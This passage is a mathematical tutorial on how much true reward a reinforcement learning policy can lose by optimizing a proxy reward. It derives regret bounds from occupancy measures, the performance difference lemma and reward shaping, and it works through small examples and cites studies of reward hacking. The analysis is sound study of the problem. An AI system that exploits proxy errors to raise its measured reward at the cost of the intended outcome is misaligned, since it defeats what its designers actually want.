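# Bounding the loss from optimizing a proxy reward with occupancy measures

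## Proxy rewards, regret and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, with numerical rewards. The agent acts, collects a reward at each step, and changes its behaviour to collect more. For many tasks nobody has a formula for what they want, so designers write down a proxy reward or fit one to human judgements. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a test case in which a few autonomous cars regulate the traffic around them. The designer cares about total commute time but rewards average vehicle speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but an agent trained to raise average speed may drive differently, and the correlation may then fail.

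The designer cares about the true reward, $R$, but the agent trains on a proxy reward, $\tilde R$. If the proxy is slightly wrong, the policy that maximizes it may do worse on the true reward than the best policy would. A bound is a maximum for this loss, calculated from the error in the proxy. The main tool for deriving one is the occupancy measure, which records the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation.

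A small error in the proxy reward can cause a large loss, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent waits a long time in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward $M$, and returns to the common state. The proxy equals the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it is $M/20$. The agent reaches the goal so rarely that the policy maximizing the proxy stays in the intermediate state forever, collecting $M/20$ at every step. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average that any policy in this environment can get. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a similar construction, in which adding a bonus to three state-action transitions produced proxies whose optimal policies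 were at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return, while the reference policy was at the 40th.

Both constructions are designed to produce failure, so they show that it can happen but not how often. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on frequency from 30,400 trials in small synthetic environments with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of cases, the true return first rose and then fell as the proxy was optimized harder. Random rewards are a poor model of carefully designed ones, so the percentage probably does not transfer.

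### Returns and regret

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Here it has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution $\mu_0$ over start states, probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$.

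The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now a weight of $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward under policy $\pi$. With a reward of 1 at every step, that sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

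Totals that grow with the discount factor are awkward to compare with errors in single rewards. The normalized return removes the growth by multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$:

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

This is $1-\gamma$ times the average value of the start states. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does $J$. From here on, returns are normalized unless stated otherwise, but values $V$ are not. Laidlaw and colleagues also normalize returns this way. Much of the literature leaves the factor out, so returns in formulas from those papers need to be multiplied by $1-\gamma$ before comparing.

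Regret is the loss that the bounds are about. It is the best true return that any policy can achieve minus the true return of the policy in question:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', R) - J(\pi, R).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues use the more familiar term "reward hacking" when a policy optimized for a proxy gets less true return than a reference policy, the one on whose states and actions the proxy initially looked good. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) adopt that definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. A policy that beats the reference policy does not count as reward hacking under this definition, but it can still have a large regret if a much better policy was available.

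### Return as an average over occupancy

The occupancy measure of a policy gives each pair of state and action a number, the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains how to read the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ as a probability. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ sum to 1 over all $t$, so they form a probability distribution over time steps. If we draw a time step from this distribution, run the policy up to that step, and record the state and action, then $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of recording $(s,a)$.

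The normalized return is the average reward under this distribution. The derivation takes three moves. First, bring the expectation inside the sum over time, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and the weights shrink geometrically:

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_t,a_t)].$$

Next, write each expectation as a sum over the pairs that could occur at time $t$:

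$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s, a_t=a)\, R(s,a).$$

The reward $R(s,a)$ does not depend on $t$. Swapping the two sums therefore collects everything that does depend on $t$ into one factor, and that factor is the occupancy measure:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

The formula no longer has a time index, so two policies that take different routes but spend the same shares of time in the same places have the same return under any reward.

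The formula is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and the return under a sum of two rewards is the sum of the two returns. Write $D(s,a) = R(s,a) - \tilde R(s,a)$ for the reward error. Then for any one policy

$$J(\pi,R) - J(\pi,\tilde R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, D(s,a),$$

so the proxy misjudges a policy by exactly the average error over the places where that policy goes. Regret is harder, since it compares two policies, and the two may go to different places.

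### Which occupancy measures are possible

An agent cannot spend its time wherever it likes, because it has to get there. The flow equations express this constraint. For every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\, \mu(s',a').$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$. The right side adds the time from starting in $s$ to the time from transitions into $s$ from any state, including $s$ itself. The transition term has an extra factor of $\gamma$ because those arrivals happen one step later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the equation as a conservation law, in which the discounted rate at which the process enters a state equals the rate at which it leaves.

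Summing the equations over all states gives $T = (1-\gamma) + \gamma T$, where $T$ is the total occupancy, so $T = 1$. Any nonnegative solution is therefore a probability distribution without a separate normalization constraint, as Cevher (2025) notes in his EPFL lectures.

Every policy's occupancy measure solves the flow equations. The converse holds too, and it makes the equations useful. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that every nonnegative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy, and one can read the policy off by dividing within each state:

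$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')}.$$

In a state with zero occupancy the division fails, and the policy may do anything there, since it never arrives.

Finitely many linear equations and nonnegativity define the set of occupancy measures, so it is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cube, usually in many dimensions. With two states and two actions, an occupancy measure has four entries, but the flow equations constrain them, so the polytope is two-dimensional. Karwowski and colleagues note that in general it lies in a space of dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$, with one dimension for each free choice a policy has. Its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof.

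The set of occupancy measures is convex. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin at the start and then follows one of two policies. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. This average still solves the flow equations, so a single policy with no initial coin flip has the same occupancy measure and the same return.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, show that any policy that uses its history has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure, so memory adds no new occupancy measures either. Their example has one state and two actions, one that loops back and one that ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that loops once and then stops has discounted visits of 1 to the first action and 0.9 to the second, so its memoryless counterpart loops with probability 1/1.9, about 0.53, at every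 step. The first policy always takes two steps and the second takes a random number, but their discounted visits are the same. Bounds for memoryless policies therefore also hold for policies with memory.

Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state it as choosing the nonnegative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ that maximize the sum of $\mu(s,a)R(s,a)$ while satisfying the flow equations. The reward acts as a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the best policy's occupancy measure is the point of the polytope furthest in that direction, which can always be taken to be a corner.

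The geometry explains why small errors in the reward can cause large losses. Tilting the reward a little usually leaves the same corner of the polytope optimal, but tilting it past the perpendicular to an edge makes the optimum jump to the other end of that edge. In the example of Marklund and colleagues, which uses long-run averages instead of discounting, the polytope is a very flat triangle because no policy can visit the valuable goal often. The true reward and the perpendicular to the top edge both point almost straight up, so a small tilt is enough to move the reward past the perpendicular.

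Other errors cause no loss. If the proxy is 0.3 too high everywhere, every policy's return is 0.3 too high and the ranking of policies does not change. More generally, an error perpendicular to the affine space that the polytope spans shifts all returns equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove such components by projection before measuring the angle between two rewards, and they show that if the projected angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies alike.

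### An example with two destinations

A three-state environment shows how a proxy can match the true reward on nearly all of the reference policy's data and still lead to a bad policy when optimized. The agent starts in $s_0$ and goes to either L or X, then stays there forever. The true reward is 0 in $s_0$, 0.5 in L and 0 in X. The proxy reward is the same except that it is 1 in X. The discount factor is 0.9. The reference policy, which supplied the data for checking the proxy, picks X 1% of the time.

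Let a policy go to L with probability $q$. The agent is in $s_0$ only at time 0, so its occupancy there is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The flow equation for L is $\mu(L) = 0.9\,(0.1q + \mu(L))$, so $\mu(L) = 0.9q$, and the occupancy of X is the remaining $0.9(1-q)$. The reference policy has $q = 0.99$.

| | $s_0$ | L | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward $R$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy reward $\tilde R$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
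| Absolute reward error $\lvert D\rvert$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Occupancy, reference policy | 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.009 |
| Occupancy, always L | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Occupancy, always X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The average absolute reward error, weighted by the reference policy's occupancy, is $0.009 \times 1 = 0.009$. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so the proxy looks excellent by this measure. The correlation between the two rewards over the same distribution is about 0.82.

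Always going to L earns a true return of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, the highest of any policy. That policy also scores 0.45 under the proxy, but always going to X scores 0.9, so the proxy-optimal policy always goes to X. Its true return is 0 and its regret is 0.45, fifty times the average error in the data. The reference policy has a higher true return, 0.4455, so this is also reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy-optimal policy spends 100 times as much of its time in X as the reference policy did.

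The polytope in this case is a line segment, with "always L" at one end and "always X" at the other. Along it the true return is $0.45q$ and the proxy return is $0.9 - 0.45q$, so any gain in proxy return is an equal loss in true return. An error in the reward of $s_0$ would cause no regret, however large, because every policy spends the same 0.1 of its time there. An error at X can cause regret. If the proxy reward there were 0.49, the optimizer would still choose L and the regret would be zero. At 0.51 it would switch to X, and the regret would be the full 0.45. Raising the proxy reward further, to 1 or to 1,000, would increase the average error in the data but not the regret.

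## Deriving the basic bound when the environment stays the same

In the example with two destinations, an error of 1 at X caused a regret of 0.45, while an error of any size at $s_0$ would have caused none. An exact formula for regret explains both results, and dropping terms from it gives the usual bounds. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi^*$ a policy with the highest true return. The agent trains and acts in the same environment, so the occupancy measures of both policies satisfy the same flow equations.

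In *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) treat occupancy measures and rewards as vectors and write a return as their inner product, $\langle \mu_\pi, R\rangle = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$. This notation keeps the formulas below short.

### The regret identity

Regret is $J(\pi^*,R) - J(\hat\pi,R)$. Adding and subtracting the proxy returns of both policies splits it into three differences:

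$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*,R) - J(\pi^*,\tilde R)}_{\langle \mu_{\pi^*},\,D\rangle} + \underbrace{J(\hat\pi,\tilde R) - J(\hat\pi,R)}_{-\langle \mu_{\hat\pi},\,D\rangle} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*,\tilde R) - J(\hat\pi,\tilde R)}_{-\text{(proxy lead of }\hat\pi)}.$$

Two of them compare the true and proxy returns of a single policy, and linearity turns each of those into an average reward error. The remaining one is the trained policy's lead in proxy return with the sign reversed. Therefore

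$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \langle \mu_{\pi^*}, D\rangle - \langle \mu_{\hat\pi}, D\rangle - \big[J(\hat\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi^*,\tilde R)\big].$$

The derivation uses no inequality, so the identity holds for every policy and every proxy, including policies that nobody trained on the proxy.

Since $D$ is the true reward minus the proxy reward, $\langle \mu_{\pi^*}, D\rangle$ is positive when the proxy undervalues what the best policy does, and $-\langle \mu_{\hat\pi}, D\rangle$ is positive when the proxy overvalues what the trained policy does. In the example, the best policy always goes to L, where the proxy is correct, so its average error is 0. The trained policy spends 0.9 of its time in X, where $D = -1$, which contributes 0.9 to the regret. The trained policy's proxy return is 0.9 and the best policy's is 0.45, so the trained policy leads by 0.45 on the proxy. The regret is $0 + 0.9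 - 0.45 = 0.45$, as before.

The proxy overestimates the trained policy's reward by 0.9 in total. Half of that offsets the true reward the policy gives up by avoiding L, and the other half is the policy's proxy lead. If the total overestimate stays fixed, a larger lead therefore means a smaller regret.

### The uniform bound

Suppose the proxy is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, so $|D(s,a)| \le \varepsilon$ for every state and action, and suppose that $\hat\pi$ maximizes the proxy return. Then its proxy lead cannot be negative, and dropping it from the identity can only raise the right-hand side. Occupancy measures are probability distributions, so each average error lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It follows that

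$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

For total discounted return, which omits the factor $1-\gamma$, the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the trained policy loses at most 0.02 per step on average, or 2 out of a possible total of 100. The factor of 2 is there because the proxy can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the trained one at the same time.

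No smaller bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ alone is possible. Suppose there is one state with two actions that both return to it. The true reward is $2\varepsilon$ for the first action and 0 for the second, and the proxy reward is $\varepsilon$ for both, so the error is exactly $\varepsilon$ for each action. Since the proxy rewards are tied, an optimizer may choose the second action forever and lose $2\varepsilon$ per step. Even without a tie, the regret can be arbitrarily close to $2\varepsilon$. If we lower both the true reward and the proxy reward of the first action by a tiny amount $\eta$, the errors stay the same, the second action has the strictly higher proxy reward, and the regret is $2\varepsilon - \eta$.

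In other environments the bound can be far too high, and three cheap refinements show why.

The range of the error, $\max D - \min D$, can always replace $2\varepsilon$ in the bound, because two averages of $D$ cannot differ by more than this range. In the example with two destinations, $D$ runs from $-1$ to 0, so the bound falls from 2 to 1.

Time that both policies spend on the same state-action pairs also cancels. Let $o = \sum_{s,a}\min(\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a),\mu_{\hat\pi}(s,a))$ be the share of time they have in common. The regret is then at most $(1-o)$ times the range of the error. When the rewards depend only on the state, we can compute $o$ from the shares of time in each state. In the example, both policies spend 0.1 of their time in $s_0$, so $o = 0.1$ and the bound is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

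Because the polytope has finitely many corners, a small enough bound on the regret implies that the regret is exactly zero. If the bound is smaller than the gap between the highest and next highest true returns among the deterministic policies, every proxy-optimal corner is also optimal for the true reward, and so is every mixture of them. In the example the gap is 0.45. If the proxy reward at X were 0.49, the range of the error would be 0.49 and the refined bound would be $0.9 \times 0.49 = 0.441$, so the regret would be zero. The refined bound reaches 0.45 at a proxy reward of 0.5, where L and X are equally good under the proxy. This argument rarely helps in a large environment, because two deterministic policies may differ only in a state that neither visits often, which makes the gap tiny.

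### When training stops short of the maximum

Training seldom finds the exact maximizer of the proxy. Suppose the proxy return of $\hat\pi$ is within $\delta$ of the highest possible, in normalized units. Then $\hat\pi$ may trail $\pi^*$ on the proxy by up to $\delta$, and the identity gives

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\varepsilon + \delta.$$

The extra term covers the worst case, in which the proxy return that training failed to reach would also have been true return. But reaching that proxy return can instead lower the true return. In the example, the reference policy, which goes to X 1% of the time, has a proxy return of 0.4545, which is 0.4455 below the maximum. It spends 0.009 of its time at X, and its proxy return is 0.0045 higher than the best policy's, so by the identity its regret is only $0.009 - 0.0045 = 0.0045$. Its bound is $2 + 0.4455$, which is higher than the bound for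 the proxy-optimal policy, even though the proxy-optimal policy's regret is a hundred times larger. An upper bound of this form therefore cannot show when stopping optimization early would help.

Using the bound also requires knowing $\delta$, but $\delta$ depends on the highest proxy return, which is usually unknown. A lemma about advantages gives an upper bound on $\delta$ and a second way to derive the regret bound.

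### The performance difference lemma

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the gain from taking $a$ once instead of doing what $\pi$ would do. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and to analyse it they proved that the gap in return between any two policies is an average advantage:

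$$J(\pi',R) - J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi'}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The weights come from one policy and the advantages from the other. Kakade and Langford normalize both the returns and the advantages, so their version has a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) normalizes neither and has the same factor. The factor cancels if only the returns are normalized.

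The proof follows a run of $\pi'$ and keeps track of the values that $\pi$ would assign to the states along the way. Consider the sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big].$$

The term $\gamma^{t+1}V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ from step $t$ cancels the term $-\gamma^{t+1}V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ from step $t+1$. Everything cancels except $-V^\pi(s_0)$, since the values are bounded and $\gamma^t$ shrinks to zero. A sum that collapses like this is called telescoping. Now add the discounted rewards of the run to both sides and take the expectation under $\pi'$:

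$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)\big].$$

Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the expected value of the bracket is $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ turns the left side into the average advantage under $\mu_{\pi'}$ and the right side into the difference in normalized returns.

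In the example, the policy that always goes to X has values $V(s_0)=0$, $V(L)=0.5/0.1=5$ and $V(X)=0$. Under this policy, going to L from $s_0$ has advantage $0.9\times 5 - 0 = 4.5$. The best policy takes that action with occupancy 0.1, and its other actions have zero advantage, so by the lemma the regret is $0.1\times 4.5 = 0.45$.

### The bound through advantages

Applied to the true reward, the lemma turns regret into an average advantage of the trained policy, weighted by the best policy's occupancy:

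$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)\,A^{\hat\pi}_R(s,a).$$

The subscript marks the reward that defines the advantage. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the reward, so $A^{\hat\pi}_R = A^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde R} + A^{\hat\pi}_D$, where $A^{\hat\pi}_D$ is the advantage when the error is the reward. By the lemma again, the average of $A^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde R}$ is $J(\pi^*,\tilde R) - J(\hat\pi,\tilde R)$, which is at most zero if $\hat\pi$ maximizes the proxy. That leaves only the average of $A^{\hat\pi}_D$ to bound.

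Bounding the difference between $Q_D^{\hat\pi}$ and $V_D^{\hat\pi}$ at each state and action separately gives a looser bound than the identity. If every error is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, then $V_D^{\hat\pi}$ and $Q_D^{\hat\pi}$ are at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and their difference is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The normalized regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in total return. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the total is 200, compared with 2 from the identity. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100.

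The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from counting the same errors many times. Written out,

$$A^{\hat\pi}_D(s,a) = D(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V_D^{\hat\pi}(s') - V_D^{\hat\pi}(s),$$

and $V_D^{\hat\pi}(s)$ already contains all the errors that $\hat\pi$ would meet from $s$ onward. A separate bound at each step charges for that whole future again at every step. If we average over a run of $\pi^*$ before bounding anything, the value terms telescope as they did in the proof of the lemma. What remains is $\langle\mu_{\pi^*},D\rangle - \langle\mu_{\hat\pi},D\rangle$, which is at most $2\varepsilon$. So the advantage route arrives at the same bound as the identity, as long as one sums before taking absolute values.

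*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) proves a more general identity for two policies, each optimal for its own reward and environment. If the environments are the same, it reduces to the regret identity, with the proxy lead written as an average advantage. Wei's upper bound then adds the average absolute value of that advantage. This bound is valid but looser than necessary, because the trained policy is optimal for the proxy, so the advantage term can only lower the regret and we can drop it. The reward error in Wei's bound has a single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in the uniform bound.

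### When advantages are the better tool

The squared factor also arises from treating the reward error as an error in action values. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in their draft textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent which picks the action with the highest estimated $Q$ in every state loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest estimation error in total return. A reward error of $\varepsilon$ can shift the optimal action values by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

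Although each fact is sharp, combining them gives a loose bound. Take the one-state environment again with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The true optimal action values are 2 for the good action and 1.98 for the bad one, and the proxy's are 1 for both. The proxy's values are off by 1 and 0.98, so the textbook result gives a bound of 200, but the actual loss is 2. Both values are too low by nearly the same amount, and only the 0.02 difference between the errors affects the choice. Suppose instead that the agent has no proxy reward, only an estimate of 1.99 for each action. The largest error is then 0.01, the textbook bound is 2, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses exactly 2.

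If we know how far the proxy reward can be from the true reward, the identity is better than the bound through action values. If the error is in an estimated value function, there may be no fixed reward error to telescope, and the bound through action values is the right one. This is usual in reinforcement learning with function approximation, where a model such as a neural network learns to predict $Q$ from data. For algorithms that re-estimate values in every round, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues quote a loss of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error in the values.

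Advantages are also the practical way to limit $\delta$, the shortfall on the proxy. By the lemma, a policy $\pi$ beats $\hat\pi$ on the proxy by the average of $A^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde R}$ under $\mu_\pi$, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Hence

$$\delta \le \max_{s,a}A^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde R}(s,a).$$

One can use this without finding the proxy-optimal policy, but the maximum has to run over all states that a better policy might visit, not only those that $\hat\pi$ visits. An agent estimates advantages in the states it reaches, but its distance from the optimum depends on the advantages in the states that an optimal policy reaches. Kakade and Langford call this difference a measure mismatch.

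They illustrate how bad the mismatch can be with a chain of states in which two actions lead left, one leads right, and the goal is at the right-hand end. With 50 states, a policy that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Since the agent has never seen the goal, any sensible estimate of how to improve that policy would be zero. The estimated advantages would therefore look like those of an optimal policy, even though the policy could fall far short of optimal. Using errors in visited states to bound errors in unvisited ones requires an assumption about how well the data cover them.

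### Errors that cost nothing

The reward error enters the identity only through the difference between two averages, $\langle\mu_{\pi^*},D\rangle - \langle\mu_{\hat\pi},D\rangle$. If $D$ has the same average under every achievable occupancy measure, as a constant error does, this difference is zero for any two policies. A proxy-optimal policy then has no regret, and any other policy's regret equals its shortfall on the proxy.

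A larger family of errors with this property is known from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal and speed up learning. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. To average $F$ under an occupancy measure $\mu$, gather the terms that contain $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$:

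$$\langle\mu,F\rangle = \sum_s\Phi(s)\Big[\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\mu(s',a') - \sum_a\mu(s,a)\Big].$$

By the flow equations, each bracket equals $-(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)$. The average is therefore $-(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\Phi(s)$, which depends on the start states and the potential but not on the policy.

Constants are a special case, since the potential $\Phi(s) = -k/(1-\gamma)$ gives $F = k$ everywhere. The harmless error at $s_0$ in the example is another special case, with a potential that is nonzero only at $s_0$.

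If some policy takes every action in every state with positive probability, the shaping terms above are the only errors with the same average under every policy. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, note that the flow equations exactly characterize the achievable occupancies. A linear function that is constant on the solutions of a set of linear equations must be a weighted combination of those equations, and weighting each state's flow equation by $\Phi(s)$ gives the shaping terms. A reward has $|S||A|$ entries. The shaping terms account for $|S|$ of them, and the remaining $|S|(|A|-1)$ match the dimension of the polytope.

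*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping and traced some well-known failures of shaped rewards to bonuses that do not have this form. For example, a bonus for entering a state with no penalty for leaving it can make it worthwhile to walk in circles. The paper also contains a converse, that shaping is the only added reward sure to be safe without further knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Other additions may lead to a suboptimal policy, but some are harmless. In the example with state X, a proxy reward of 0.49 at X is not a shaping term and still causes no regret.

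*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. This is useful in practice for proxies learned from people, because the data often don't determine which of several rewards is right. If the candidates differ only by shaping, it does not matter which one the agent trains on in the same environment.

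The uniform bound does count these errors. In the example, let the proxy be the true reward plus shaping with $\Phi(X) = 10$ and a potential of zero elsewhere. Moving from $s_0$ to X then has a proxy reward of $0.9\times 10 = 9$, and each step in X has a proxy reward of $9 - 10 = -1$. Always going to X has a proxy return of $0.1\times 9 - 0.9\times 1 = 0$, the same as its true return, so the optimizer still chooses L. Regret is zero, but the largest error is 9 and the uniform bound is 18. If $D$ is a shaping term with potential $\Phi$, its total over any run telescopes to $-\Phi$ of the first state, so $V_D^{\hat\pi} = -\Phi$ and $A_D^{\hat\pi}$ is zero at every state and action. The advantage bound is therefore exact here, although it was too large by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the one-state environment.

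The advantage is a shaped reward with potential $V^\pi$, so setting $\Phi = V^\pi$ in the calculation above gives a second proof of the performance difference lemma, directly from the flow equations.

Shaping can also tighten the bound when the error is only partly of this form. A policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $\tilde R + F$, so we may add whichever shaping term brings the proxy closest to the true reward and apply the uniform bound to the result. For the original proxy, which gives a reward of 1 at X, the best potentials are 4.5 at $s_0$, 4.5 at L and 5.5 at X. The error then has absolute value 0.45 at every state and action, so the bound becomes 0.9.

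| Bound on the regret in the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Twice the largest error | 2 |
| Range of the error | 1 |
| Range of the error times the share of time the policies do not have in common | 0.9 |
| Twice the largest error after the best shaping | 0.9 |
| Actual regret | 0.45 |

### Changes of scale

Multiplying the reward by a positive number also causes no regret. If $\tilde R = cR$ with $c > 0$, every proxy return is $c$ times the true return, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and a policy that maximizes the proxy return also maximizes the true return. If $c \neq 1$, the error $D = (1-c)R$ has different averages under policies with different true returns. But the policy that maximizes the proxy has the same true return as the best policy, so the two average errors in the identity cancel, and the proxy lead is zero. The uniform bound overstates the regret because it limits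 each average separately, which allows one to be $\varepsilon$ and the other $-\varepsilon$. With true rewards between 0 and 1 and $c = 10$, the largest error can be 9 and the bound 18, while the regret is zero.

The remedy is to rescale the proxy before comparing. A policy that maximizes $\tilde R$ also maximizes $k\tilde R + F$ for any $k>0$ and any shaping term $F$, so the identity applies with that reward as the proxy. For a policy that falls short of the proxy maximum by $\delta$, it gives

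$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\max_{s,a}\big|R(s,a) - k\tilde R(s,a) - F(s,a)\big| + k\delta,$$

and we may choose the $k$ and $F$ that make the right side smallest. Some measures of distance between rewards remove shaping and scale in a similar way before comparing.

The best $k$ also gives a hint about the quality of the proxy. In the example, the smallest bound for a given $k$ is $0.45(1+k)$, so shrinking the proxy always lowers the bound, which approaches 0.45 as $k$ goes to zero. In that limit the proxy drops out of the formula, leaving the gap between the best and the worst policy. The loss of any policy stays within that gap, even if the policy was chosen without looking at the proxy. A proxy that is useful for choosing between L and X would have its smallest bound at some positive $k$.

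## Carrying an error measured on training data to the states the policy reaches

The uniform bound needs a limit on the reward error at every state and action, but designers can usually measure only an average. They check the proxy on a sample of states and actions, and the sample comes from the reference policy. Let $\nu$ be the reference policy's occupancy measure. The measured error is then

$$\langle\nu,|D|\rangle = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,|D(s,a)|.$$

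The regret identity also contains averages of the error, but under the occupancy measures of the best policy $\pi^*$ and the trained policy $\hat\pi$. A change of measure rewrites an average under one distribution in terms of another, and how much it loosens the bound depends on how far apart the two distributions are.

### Why a small average error does not limit regret

In the example with two destinations, suppose the reference policy goes to X with probability $p$ instead of 1%. The average error is then $0.9p$, which we can make as small as we like by shrinking $p$. The proxy-optimal policy still always goes to X, and its regret is still 0.45. A useful bound must therefore depend on something besides the average error.

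Training also tends to move the policy towards places where the proxy is too high. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. Since the average error of a policy is its true return minus its proxy return,

$$\langle\nu,D\rangle - \langle\mu_{\hat\pi},D\rangle = \big[J(\hat\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)\big] - \big[J(\hat\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\big].$$

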